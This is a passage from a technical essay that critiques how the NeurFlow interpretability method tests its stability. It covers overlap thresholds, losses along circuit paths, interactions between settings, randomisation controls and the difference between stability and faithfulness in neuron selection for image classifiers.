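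The bar of 0.8 comes from Méloux and colleagues, who offer it as a preliminary guideline for circuits and say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. To compare NeurFlow with it, a reader has to convert an average overlap into an average Jaccard index, and the average alone gives only a range. For a single target with overlap r, the index is

$$J(r) = \frac{r}{32 - r}$$

This curve bends upwards, which gives both limits:

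- *Lower limit.* The average of an upward-bending function is at least its value at the average, so the average index is at least J(14) = 14/18 = 0.778. This is the result if every target has an overlap of 14.
- *Upper limit.* The curve lies on or below the straight line from J(0) = 0 to J(16) = 1, so J(r) is at most r/16. The average index is therefore at most 14/16 = 0.875, which would require every target to keep all its neurons or none.

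ResNet50's Jaccard index at k = 190 could be above or below 0.8, depending on how the lost neurons are distributed across targets, and the result can be misleading. If all 50 targets lose two neurons each, the index is 0.778 and the method fails. If 40 targets lose none and ten lose ten each, the index is 0.846 and the method passes, even though it is useless for a fifth of the targets. The average overlap is the same in both cases, but the index is higher when the losses are concentrated in fewer targets. GoogLeNet's lowest average overlap, 14.9, gives an index between 0.87 and 0.93, so it passes however the losses are distributed.

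Méloux and colleagues' guideline applies to circuits extracted from at least 100 bootstrap samples of the same size and compared in every possible pair. It is meant to show whether the result would hold on different data. Cao and colleagues kept the images fixed, used nested samples of different sizes and compared each one with a single baseline, so clearing the guideline's threshold would not show this. NeurFlow could pass Cao and colleagues' test with an index of 0.9 and still fail the bootstrap test if new photographs of bees led to different neurons.

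The threshold is also high compared with results in the field it was written for. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues extracted from bootstrap samples had an average index of only 0.561.

A threshold is more useful if the researcher bases it on the study's purpose and sets it before seeing the results. Someone who plans to inspect all 16 neurons might accept two replacements, while someone who plans to edit the top three should require those three to stay the same. The estimate then needs a confidence interval. Nogueira and colleagues provide a test, for independent samples, of whether a method's true stability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold were 14 of 16, ResNet50's average of 14.0 at k = 190 would equal it, and results from 50 targets could not show that the true average was higher.

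### What the selected set leaves out

The k patches also affect NeurFlow's groups of images, connection weights, groups of neurons and labels, none of which the overlap test measured.

**Semantic groups.** A neuron may respond to several unrelated features, so NeurFlow sorts its k patches into groups. It describes each patch by the average activation of every neuron in the preceding layer and clusters patches with similar descriptions. It tries two or more groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. A small change in the scores can therefore take the result from two groups to five. The 50 baseline patches are also among the 190, so a researcher could check whether those 50 are grouped the same way when all 190 are clustered. The adjusted Rand index would suit this comparison because it measures how often two groupings agree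 on whether a pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance.

**Edge weights.** For every semantic group V_{a,j} of target *a*, NeurFlow gives each selected neuron a connection weight:

$$w(a, s_i, V_{a,j}) = \frac{T(a, s_i, V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s \in S_a} |T(a, s, V_{a,j})|}$$

S_a is the selected set. The denominator is the sum of the scores of all selected neurons, so replacing one of them changes the weights of the others. The weights can also change while the set stays the same. If the toy example's patches form one group, neuron A has a weight of 0.60 at k = 1, 0.61 at k = 2 and 0.65 at k = 3, while the selected set remains A and B. When C replaces B at k = 4, A's weight falls to 0.61.

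**Neuron groups.** NeurFlow next combines selected neurons that respond to similar features, using the semantic groups of each neuron's own top k patches. Changing k therefore affects this step even if all 16 neurons stay the same. Cao and colleagues use the groups to judge whether an image contains a feature such as pink petals. Their score divides each neuron's activation by its maximum and takes the geometric mean, which is close to zero if any one neuron barely activates. To reduce this sensitivity, they use only the five neurons closest to the group's centre. Five neurons at 0.8 give a score of 0.8. If a different k replaces one of them with a neuron at 0.01, the score falls to 0.33.

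GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, looks at example patches from each group and writes a label describing what they have in common. The instructions allow it to ignore outliers, so it might produce the same label at k = 50 and k = 190 even if the second group contained many unrelated patches. The wording can also vary between runs on the same images. A fair test would label the same patches several times to measure that variation, then compare labels across values of k.

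### Losses along a path

NeurFlow's test compares selected sets for one target at a time, but the finished circuit links many targets. When k changes, a path from the class output down through three layers stays in the circuit only if each of its three neurons is still selected for the target above it.

Suppose that every target keeps exactly 14 of its 16 neurons. At the baseline there are 16³ = 4,096 paths of three steps. At the new k, the output neuron keeps 14 of its branches, each of the surviving neurons keeps 14 of its own, and so on, which leaves 14³ = 2,744 of the original paths. The share that survives is

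$$\left(\frac{14}{16}\right)^3 = 0.875^3 = 0.67$$

The table applies the same calculation to three of the averages that Cao and colleagues report.

| Steps from the output | ResNet50, k = 60 (15.6 of 16) | GoogLeNet, k = 190 (14.9 of 16) | ResNet50, k = 190 (14.0 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 81% | 67% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% | 51% |
| 10 | 78% | 49% | 26% |

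These percentages are illustrative because real losses will vary between targets. The 50 random targets may not represent the neurons that NeurFlow visits, and the loss may vary by layer. Losses near the output remove the most paths. Losing one neuron at the first step removes 256 of the 4,096 paths, while losing one at the third step removes only one path.

The calculation also treats every path as equally important. If the lost neurons are always the weakest, the paths that carry most of the weight will survive more often. For example, if the two neurons lost at each step account for only 4% of the connection weight, the surviving paths would carry 0.96³, or about 88%, of the baseline weight after three steps, compared with 67% when all paths count equally.

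A circuit is less likely to lose a neuron than a path. NeurFlow pools the selected neurons of all the targets in a layer, so a neuron that one target drops may stay in the circuit because another target still selects it. If two targets select a neuron and each has an independent one-in-eight chance of dropping it, the chance that both drop it is one in 64. The circuit would therefore keep most of its neurons while many of the connections between them changed.

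For the bee photographs, Cao and colleagues showed groups from the last block of ResNet50, directly below the classifier. These groups are one step from the output, so compounding hardly affects them. It has more effect on an explanation that traces petals back to edges and colours many layers down. To measure the loss, a researcher could build the whole circuit for a class at k = 50 and again at k = 190, then count the shared neurons, connections and paths at each depth.

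## Thresholds and other settings the check holds fixed

When Cao and colleagues varied k, they kept τ at 16 and left the attribution formula, the photographs, the crop sizes and the use of only the strongest patches unchanged. Their result therefore applies to one combination of these choices. An overlap check can test most of them the same way it tests k, but it can't test τ, because anyone can calculate the overlap between two values of τ without running the network.

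### Why overlap can't test a cut-off

NeurFlow ranks the neurons of a layer once and keeps the top τ. The top 8 are therefore always among the top 16, and the Jaccard index of the two sets is 8/16 = 0.5, even if the scores are random. Cut-offs on the score also produce nested sets. In NeST, the safety-neuron method described above, every neuron more than three standard deviations above the average is also more than two above it.

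Comparing whole circuits doesn't help either. A target's k strongest patches don't depend on τ, so circuits built with τ = 8 and τ = 16 start from the same output neuron, and the larger τ = 16 circuit contains all the neurons and connections in the τ = 8 circuit.

Other parts of the explanation do change with τ. Three steps below the output, τ = 8 gives up to 512 paths and τ = 16 gives up to 4,096. Adding neurons also shrinks the existing connection weights, because they are relative to the selected set's total score. In the toy example at k = 2, neuron A's score stays at 11, but its weight falls from 0.61 with τ = 2 to 0.52 with τ = 3 and 0.48 with τ = 4.

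### Methods that search for a set

The guarantee no longer holds when a method searches for the best set of a given size. Suppose a classifier is given only parts of a photograph of a bee on a flower. Its score for "bee" is 0.4 with the flower alone, 0.3 with either half of the bee alone, 0.6 with the flower and one half, and 0.9 with both halves. The best single region is the flower, but the best pair is the two halves of the bee, so the two sets don't overlap. A method that adds one region at a time would start with the flower and keep it in every larger set.

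Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, present a method called TRACE that searches for such sets. It divides an image into 64 regions and, for image classifiers, looks for the eight that best support the prediction:

1. Draw 32 random masks, each of which leaves exactly eight regions visible.
2. Run the model on each masked image and record its score for the target.
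3. Keep the seven masks with the highest scores.
4. Make the regions that occur often in those seven more likely to be drawn.
5. Repeat for five rounds and return the best mask found.

The search tries at most 160 of about 4.4 billion possible masks, so it may not find the best one. But it finds combinations that a step-by-step search misses. Gu and colleagues measured the model's average score as regions appear in order of importance. On correctly classified images, starting the step-by-step search from TRACE's mask raised this average from 0.843 to 0.868 for one network and from 0.841 to 0.848 for another.

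For a method like this, comparing the sets for two sizes is informative, but it needs its own correction for chance. Two random sets of sizes τ₁ and τ₂, drawn from n regions, share τ₁τ₂/n members on average. With sizes 8 and 16 and 64 regions, that is 2, or a quarter of the smaller set. If the two sets found by the method share six regions, the corrected overlap is (6 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.67. The researcher should also repeat the search at a single size with different random seeds, because some of the difference between two sizes will come from variation between runs, which Gu and colleagues describe as small.

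NeurFlow's definition of core concept neurons also requires a search for the best set of a given size, and the best set of 8 neurons may not be contained in the best set of 16. NeurFlow's sets are nested only because the method ranks neurons as a shortcut instead of doing this search.

### Repeating the conclusion at other cut-offs

A useful way to test a ranking method's cut-off is to check whether the study's conclusion holds at other values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides an example. The paper claims that tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans share more neurons in a language model than tasks that rely on different ones. It tests 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning.

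For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks. The index averaged 12.9% across six models for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test the difference, they shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time, which gave a p-value below 0.0001.

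The researchers report that the result held for cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%, a hundredfold range. Unlike a comparison of nested sets, this test could have failed. If two domains used different neurons at the top of their rankings but the same ones further down, the separation would have appeared only at strict cut-offs.

Replacing the activations of the neurons selected for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This pattern was also consistent across cut-offs.

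It is harder to compare the size of the gap across cut-offs than to compare whether there is one. A looser cut-off produces more overlap by chance, which pushes the ratio between the two averages towards 1. The table below shows how large this effect would be if the chance-corrected overlap stayed the same as at 0.1%. Only the first row contains measured values.

| Share of neurons selected | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio |
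|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.9 |
| 5% | 15.4% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 23.6% | 14.0% | 1.7 |

A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that the domains merge further down the ranking. The corrected overlap would show whether they do, because it would fall for tasks in the same domain or rise for tasks in different domains only if the separation changed. The p-value is less useful because 46 tasks give 1,035 pairs, enough that the test could detect a difference too small to support a claim about modular organisation.

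The average could also have hidden differences between domains, because formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, enough to produce a high average by itself. The researchers checked each domain separately and found the same pattern in all four.

### NeurFlow's test of τ

Cao and colleagues tested τ by masking all but the core concept neurons and measuring how much of its accuracy the network retained, rather than by measuring overlap. With τ = 4 and τ = 8, the results differed between the two networks, and smaller values made performance less stable. They then tried 16, 20 and 24 on ten classes. The loss of accuracy became negligible at the higher values, and 20 and 24 gave nearly the same results in every layer.

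Like the test of domains, this one measures something that could have changed with the cut-off. It shows that 16 to 24 neurons per target are usually enough for the network to recognise the class. It doesn't show that the ranking is right, because any ranking eventually reaches a plateau, since nothing is masked once the set includes the whole layer. A plateau that comes earlier than it does for random neurons is better evidence that the ranking is right.

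Accuracy also barely rises once the network classifies nearly all the images correctly, even if the neurons added after that contribute a lot to the target's activation. A researcher who wants to explain one neuron in the middle of the network would learn more by measuring how closely the selected neurons reproduce that neuron's activation.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether τ = 16 leaves out important neurons. They added 50% more neurons to the selection in each layer, choosing those NeuronMCT ranked highest among the ones NeurFlow had rejected. This made almost no difference on ResNet50. On GoogLeNet it improved performance by 25% in one case, when only the selected neurons remained in layer 5b, the last block before the classifier. NeurFlow's top 16 had missed neurons in that layer that matter to the output.

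Cao and colleagues conclude that NeurFlow's selection is complete when τ is large enough. The GoogLeNet result suggests that "large enough" depends on the layer. Their definition allows τ to vary between layers, but their default is 16 for every layer.

### Settings in image attribution

Bansal and colleagues had already tested many settings of methods that highlight important pixels. They used two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a *robust* version of each, trained to withstand small changes to its input. The test images were 1,735 photographs that all four classifiers labelled correctly. As in the test of k, the researchers changed one setting at a time and measured how similar a method's new heatmap was to its heatmap at the reference setting.

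The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. LIME hides random groups of image regions to estimate each region's importance. Meaningful Perturbation gradually adjusts which small area to blur so that the prediction fails. Sliding Patch covers one square of the image at a time.

| Method and setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
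|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, sample size | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sliding Patch, one pixel larger or smaller | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sliding Patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The seed is the most arbitrary setting in the table, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Yet for GoogLeNet, changing the seed altered LIME's heatmaps about as much as large changes in patch size altered those of Sliding Patch. The seed matters because LIME draws a limited random sample, so a larger sample should reduce the seed's effect. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 samples with 1,000 and found that LIME was still sensitive to the sample size.

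The result depended on the similarity measure. LIME's heatmaps scored as much more alike under a measure based on the direction of edges. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to LIME's first step, which divides the image into regions before scoring them. Those regions have the same outlines whatever the seed, so the procedure guarantees part of the measured similarity, just as nesting guarantees some of the overlap between sets.

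A small change in a heatmap can also have a larger effect on the results people get from using it. When Sliding Patch's square was changed by one pixel, the ordinary classifiers' heatmaps still had a similarity of at least 0.92. But the error in locating the main object varied by about 0.1 for a typical image, compared with average errors of 0.35 and 0.46.

### Noise that averages out

Bansal and colleagues also compared settings by how much each changed a method's average *insertion* score over all the photographs. Insertion measures how quickly the classifier recovers its prediction as pixels reappear in order of importance. For LIME, changing the number of regions had 130.5 times as large an effect as changing the seed.

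Much of that factor comes from averaging over 1,735 images. A new seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others, so the changes mostly cancel. If the effects on different images are independent, averaging divides their spread by √1735, or about 42. Changing the number of regions can shift most images in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce that shift. The shift would be only about 130.5/42 = 3 times as large as the seed's effect on a single image.

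The same caution applies to averages over target neurons. If a researcher compared the average number of selected neurons that respond to, say, colour at two values of k, the counts for many targets could change in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. NeurFlow's overlap counts don't have this problem, because losing a neuron lowers the overlap whichever neuron replaces it.

A larger sample can also make heatmaps from different networks look more alike. As Bansal and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's sample size, the heatmaps of ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient maps of its robust version, by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. The heatmaps had become smoother and lost some of the detail that distinguished the two networks.

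Neuron rankings could behave the same way, with the selected sets becoming more stable but less specific to their targets as k grows. Repeating the earlier comparison of unrelated targets at each k would show whether this happens.

These experiments concern heatmaps, and all of them vary a single setting. Later work on circuits by Méloux and colleagues, described above, also found large differences between settings on fixed data. A test of k alone leaves out other settings that could matter.

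### Agreement between attribution methods

Changing k leaves the formula for the importance score in place, and a different formula might select other neurons. The closest evidence for NeurFlow is the comparison with NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT mentioned earlier. Besides the F1 scores of each method with NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues report how well the two methods agree with each other:

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
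|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT both look for neurons that matter to the final output, but they agree on only about half the neurons. Cao and colleagues made all the neuron sets the same size, so differences in size don't explain the disagreement.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 14 of 16 in the test of k, because that test used 50 random target neurons and looked one layer down, while the comparison of methods used ten random classes and averaged over all layers. NeurFlow also scores each neuron for its effect on a target in the next layer, whereas the other two methods score it for its effect on the output. Some of the disagreement between the methods may therefore come from measuring different effects.

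The agreement expected by chance may also differ. Two random sets that each contain a share p of a layer have an expected F1 of p. For 16 neurons out of 2,048, that is less than 0.01. But NeurFlow's circuit pools the neurons selected for many targets, and several layers below the output, this pool could make up a large part of the layer. If each set covered half the layer, an F1 of 0.49 would be no better than chance. Cao and colleagues don't report the sizes of the sets behind these averages.

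A fairer comparison would use the output neuron for a class as the target and look only at the layer directly below it, where all three methods estimate the same effect. With τ = 16 for each method, the researcher could change k and the method separately and count the lost neurons on the same scale.

Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Cao and colleagues tested seven ways of scoring neurons. They removed random combinations of neurons and checked whether combinations with higher total scores changed the target's top patches more. Integrated gradients gave the highest correlations, and Gradient SHAP, a related method, did about as well. The scoring method that NeuCEPT uses did poorly, so its low agreement with the other methods may reflect its own weakness more than a general lack of consensus.

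But two methods can do equally well on such a test and still disagree. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects, their correlation with each other can be as low as

$$0.8 \times 0.8 - \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)} = 0.28$$

The scores could then produce quite different lists. Only a direct comparison of the selected sets would show whether integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP select the same neurons.

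Researchers who use the same formula can still treat the sign of the score differently. NeurFlow ranks neurons by absolute score, while the study of modular organisation keeps only positive scores. With scores of 9, 5 and −8 and τ = 2, NeurFlow's rule selects the neurons with 9 and −8 and the positive rule selects those with 9 and 5, so half the set differs even though k, the data and the scores are the same.

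### Which activations count

Even at k = 190, the test of k covers only the strongest 7.6% of the patches, so it contains no information about weaker activations.

Those weaker activations could make up most of a neuron's total activation. For example, if a target's activation averages 10 on its top 50 patches and 1 on the other 2,450, only 17% of its total activation falls on the top 50. A neuron that supplies most of the remaining 83% might never appear in the selected set.

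In the toy example, the method's selection changes between two samples. On patches 1 and 2, A, B and C score 11, 7 and 3, so the method selects A and B. On patches 3 and 4, they score 8, 1 and 9, so it selects C and A, with C ranked first. Both samples contain two patches, so the difference comes entirely from the strength of activation.

A researcher can run the same comparison on NeurFlow by keeping k at 50 and changing which patches are in the sample. The new sample would contain every 50th patch in the ranking, from strongest to weakest, instead of the top 50. If the sets selected using the two samples had little overlap, the researcher would have to limit the claim to strong activations.

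The check also holds the pool fixed. The pool depends on the crop sizes as well as the photographs, which earlier sections covered. Adding smaller crops, or dropping the smallest ones, would probably affect the lower layers most, since their neurons tend to respond to small patches.

### Two settings at once

Testing each setting separately can miss an *interaction*, which is an effect that appears only when two settings change together. Suppose patch 1 in the toy example is an uncropped photograph, and another researcher prefers a pool without uncropped photographs. The next table shows the selected set for each combination of pool and k.

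| Pool | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With uncropped photographs | A, B (B ahead of C by 3) | A, B (B ahead by 4) |
| Without them | A, B (B ahead by 1) | A, C (C ahead by 2) |

Starting from the top left, raising k or removing the uncropped photographs leaves the selected set unchanged, but doing both replaces half of it. A researcher who checked the overlap separately for each change would find perfect agreement both times and conclude that neither setting matters.

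An interaction between the settings shows up in the scores before it shows up in the sets. With uncropped photographs in the pool, raising k increases B's lead over C by one point. Without them, it reduces the lead by three. If the settings acted independently, raising k would change the lead by the same amount in both rows, and B would still be ahead by two points in the bottom-right cell.

Bansal and colleagues changed only one setting at a time, but still found interactions in real heatmaps. With Meaningful Perturbation, a larger blur radius made the heatmaps noisier and more scattered for an ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more focused for the robust version. An average over the two networks could have shown little change. The number of optimisation steps also mattered differently for each network. The method settled after about ten steps for the robust network, while the ordinary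 network's heatmaps kept fluctuating, so a comparison between the two could depend on when the researcher stopped.

The effect of a setting can also depend on the data. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and ran Sliding Patch with squares of different sizes. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and eventually became larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank heatmap because they covered too little of the ball to change the prediction. No single size suits both images, and testing the setting on only one would give a misleading answer about the other.

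### A small factorial design

A *factorial design* reveals interactions by running every combination of a few settings. For NeurFlow, a useful version would have three settings with two values each:

- k = 50 or k = 190
- integrated gradients or Gradient SHAP
- one collection of photographs of the class, or a second collection with no photographs in common

Two values of k, two scoring methods and two sets of photographs make eight combinations. Four pairs differ only in k, four only in the scoring method and four only in the photographs. The researcher counts the neurons that change in each pair. Because the two sets of photographs are samples of the same kind, the changes between them show how much sampling noise to expect. A change caused by k or the scoring method matters more if it exceeds that level.

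The table gives invented results for one target. Each entry is the number of the 16 selected neurons that change when k goes from 50 to 190.

| Scoring method | First photographs | Second photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 6 | 5 |

The average loss of 3.75 neurons describes neither method well, because the selection is fairly stable with integrated gradients but about a third of it changes with Gradient SHAP. Testing k only with integrated gradients therefore wouldn't show that neuron attribution in general is insensitive to k. One target isn't enough for any overlap check, so the real design would repeat all eight combinations for each of, say, 50 targets.

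The eight combinations need only four rounds of scoring, because once the researcher has stored the contributions for the top 190 patches, the scores for k = 50 require only addition. Each further setting doubles the number of combinations, so five settings make 32. Statisticians often run a carefully chosen half of these, which still lets them estimate the effect of each setting and of each pair of settings, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible.

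The test can also vary the cut-off τ without any further scoring, because the method has already ranked all the neurons. This would show whether the top 8 are as stable as the top 16 when k changes. Comparing the two sets at a single k is pointless, because the top 16 always include the top 8. In the toy example, raising k from 2 to 4 keeps the same top neuron but swaps the second and third, so the overlap is 100% at τ = 1, 50% at τ = 2 and 100% at τ = 3. Cao and colleagues tested k only at τ = 16, so someone who plans to use NeurFlow with eight neurons per target would need to repeat the test at τ = 8.

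## Whether the stable neurons are the right ones

A method that ignores its inputs and always returns neurons 1 to 16 would have an overlap of 16 out of 16 at every k. It would pass any test of stability but explain nothing. Stability is how little the selected set changes, so it doesn't establish *faithfulness*, which is how well the selected neurons account for what the network does. Faithfulness needs separate evidence, usually from removing those neurons or removing everything else.

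No serious method is this crude, but a real one comes close when something other than the inputs fixes most of the ranking.

### Large weights can fix the ranking

The network's weights are the likeliest cause. Suppose the target is linear, like the output neuron for a class, so that its activation is a constant plus the sum of w_i x_i over the neurons of the preceding layer. The gradient with respect to x_i is then w_i at every point of the integrated-gradients path, and NeurFlow's importance score becomes

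$$T_i = w_i \sum_{v \in V_a} x_i(v)$$

The patches enter only through the neuron's summed activation. If activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, neuron i ranks above neuron j whenever

$$\frac{|w_i|}{|w_j|} > \frac{\sum_v x_j(v)}{\sum_v x_i(v)}$$

If neuron i's weight is ten times neuron j's, neuron j ranks higher only if its summed activation is more than ten times neuron i's. Raising k from 50 to 190 would rarely change activations that much. When weights differ far more than activations do, almost any sample selects the same neurons.

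In the invented example below, the first two neurons have large weights. Each score is the weight times the average activation.

| Neuron | Weight | Activation, target's top patches | Activation, random patches | Score, top patches | Score, random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Q | 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| R | 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

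With τ = 2, the method selects P and Q, the largest contributors to the target's activation, from either set of patches. But P and R contribute most to the difference in activation between the target's top patches and random ones. Of that 10.5-point difference, P supplies 4 points, R 3.5 and Q 3. R responds eight times as strongly to the top patches as to random ones.

NeurFlow's score can disagree with its definition of core concept neurons. A neuron that adds the same large amount to the target's activation on every patch gets a high score. But removing it lowers the activation equally on every patch, so the top k patches stay the same and the neuron doesn't matter under the definition.

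Convolutional layers work similarly, except that each connection has a weight for each position in the filter. In most ResNet50 blocks, a shortcut adds each incoming feature map directly to the outgoing one with the same number. When the target is a feature map at the end of such a block, the shortcut gives the matching feature map at the start an advantage on any patch that activates it.

### Scoring the wrong patches on purpose

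A simple control shows how much of the overlap comes from the weights:

1. Select the target's 16 neurons from its own top 50 patches, as usual.
2. Keep the same target, but compute the scores on 50 patches drawn at random from the pool.
3. Compute them again on the top 50 patches of another neuron in the target's layer.
4. Compare these two overlaps with the overlap from the test of k.

If random patches also reproduce 14 of the 16 neurons, the overlap of 14 between k = 50 and k = 190 shows only that the selection hardly depends on the patches. If they reproduce five, the patches matter, and that overlap is more informative. The earlier comparison between unrelated targets changes both the weights and the patches, so it can't separate their effects.

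The neurons may be the right ones even if the overlap is high on the wrong patches, because the target may depend on the same 16 neurons whatever the image shows. In that case the list describes the target's connections, and presenting it as an explanation of the target's response to pink petals would be misleading.

In the random-patch control, if the target's activation passes through a ReLU, it may be zero on many patches, which then contribute little or nothing to the scores. Scoring the target before the ReLU avoids this. NeurFlow's pool contains crops of only one class, so random patches from the pool for "bee" still show bees, flowers and leaves. Patches from another class make a stricter control.

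### Randomising the network

An earlier, related control changes the network and keeps the inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and moving down, and compared each method's heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the upper layers were random, while plain gradient maps did change. The paper also warned that methods that multiply a gradient by the input can produce maps that resemble the input even if the gradient is meaningless.

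For neuron selection, a researcher would randomise the weights between the preceding layer and the target, keep the original patches, and select again. The next table shows how four selection rules respond to the tests.

| Selection rule | Change k | Use another neuron's patches | Randomise the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neurons 1 to 16 | Same set | Same set | Same set |
| Largest weights | Same set | Same set | New set |
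| Largest activations | Depends on the patches | Depends on the patches | Same set |
| Weight times activation | Depends on both | Depends on both | Partly new set |

Changing k can't show that a rule uses only weights, but testing the rule on the wrong patches does. A rule that uses only activations fails the test with random weights.

The "partly new set" in the last row makes the randomised-network test hard to score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even after the layers above them are randomised. A sound method should therefore keep some of its selected neurons. They also showed that uninformative heatmaps can easily pass the test, and they advise against using it to rank methods.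 In ResNet50, the shortcuts would add to the remaining overlap because they have no weights to randomise. Randomising the weights several times would give a range of overlaps to compare against, which is more realistic than assuming the overlap should fall to τ²/n.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang tested probes like the one in NeST on control tasks with random labels. They found that probes can reach high accuracy even on these tasks, so a probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence about what the network represents.

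### NeurFlow's removal experiments

Cao and colleagues did not run these controls, but they did test whether the neurons selected at k = 50 matter. For a set S of removed neurons, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(S,a) = \frac{|V_a^{\overline{S}} \cap V_a|}{|V_a|}$$

V_a contains the target's top k patches before the removal, and the other set contains its top k patches afterward. The loss is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no patches, so removing the most important neurons should give the lowest loss.

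For each of 50 target neurons, the researchers compared selected sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons with 100 random sets each from the same layer, making 15,000 comparisons per layer for each network. The random sets had a higher loss on average in every case. Only a few had a lower loss than the selected set, and the difference was negligible.

Cao and colleagues present this as evidence that the selected sets are near-optimal, but random sets are too weak a comparison to show that. Ten neurons drawn at random from a layer of 1,024 have only about a 9% chance of including any of the ten best. A method that found only half of the best neurons would also beat nearly all 100 random sets.

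They also masked neurons and measured the classifier's accuracy on 50 random classes. Masking the selected neurons always reduced accuracy more than masking the same number of random ones. In GoogLeNet's layer 5a, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones had a minimal effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved far more accuracy than keeping only random ones.

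Random neurons may be too easy a comparison here too. Many of them probably have small activations, so masking them changes little. If masking sets activations to zero, strongly active neurons also move furthest from their normal values, which can disturb later layers even if those neurons carry no relevant information. Random neurons with average activations similar to those of the selected neurons would make a better control.

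The correlation test in which integrated gradients outperformed most other scoring methods used the same loss. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in several layers of ResNet50, but it weakened for larger combinations of neurons. The scores therefore contain information about which removals change the target's top patches.

#### The comparison with weights

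An experiment by Cao and colleagues is directly relevant to the problem of large weights. It compared attribution with the method used in earlier work on circuits in image networks, which ranked neurons by the size of the weights connecting them to the target. For each of 100 targets, they selected 16 neurons by each method, removed each set and compared the losses.

| Network | NeurFlow's average advantage in loss | Equivalent number of patches, out of 50 |
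|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.082 | 4.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.013 | 0.65 |

On ResNet50, removing NeurFlow's neurons displaced on average about four more of the target's top patches than removing the neurons with the largest weights. On GoogLeNet, the average difference was less than one patch. Cao and colleagues report no spread for either average, so a reader can't tell whether the GoogLeNet difference is distinguishable from zero.

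Stability doesn't show which of two methods finds the more important neurons. Ranking by weights doesn't use patches, so its overlap is 16 of 16 at every k. It would score higher than NeurFlow on an overlap check, but NeurFlow does better on the removal test, at least on ResNet50.

GoogLeNet's selected sets also changed less with k, as one would expect if weights determined more of its ranking. However, two networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the experiments used different targets. Counting the neurons that the two rankings share for each target would test the idea directly.

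#### Combining removal with overlap

The removal experiments show that the neurons NeurFlow selects at k = 50 matter more than random ones, and the overlap result makes it likely that most of the neurons it selects at k = 190 do too. But the set for ResNet50 loses two neurons on average at k = 190. If one of them accounts for much of the effect of removing the set, the set at k = 190 could be far less faithful.

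A researcher could settle this by removing each set and measuring the loss on both the top 50 patches and the top 190. If both sets do equally well on both collections, they are interchangeable and the choice of k matters little for this purpose. If each set does better on the patches used to select it, k has changed what the method explains. Testing on crops of new photographs as well would keep chance features of the patches used to select a set from inflating its results.

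### High overlap with an unfaithful circuit

Research on language-model circuits shows that measures of overlap and faithfulness can give very different results. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based method for scoring the connections between a model's components. Earlier papers had judged such methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits that researchers had found by hand.

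Hanna and colleagues instead measured what each circuit could do by itself. They gave the model a normal prompt, but replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a *corrupted* prompt, in which a small change calls for a different answer. If m is the resulting performance, and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on normal and corrupted prompts, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

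A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts.

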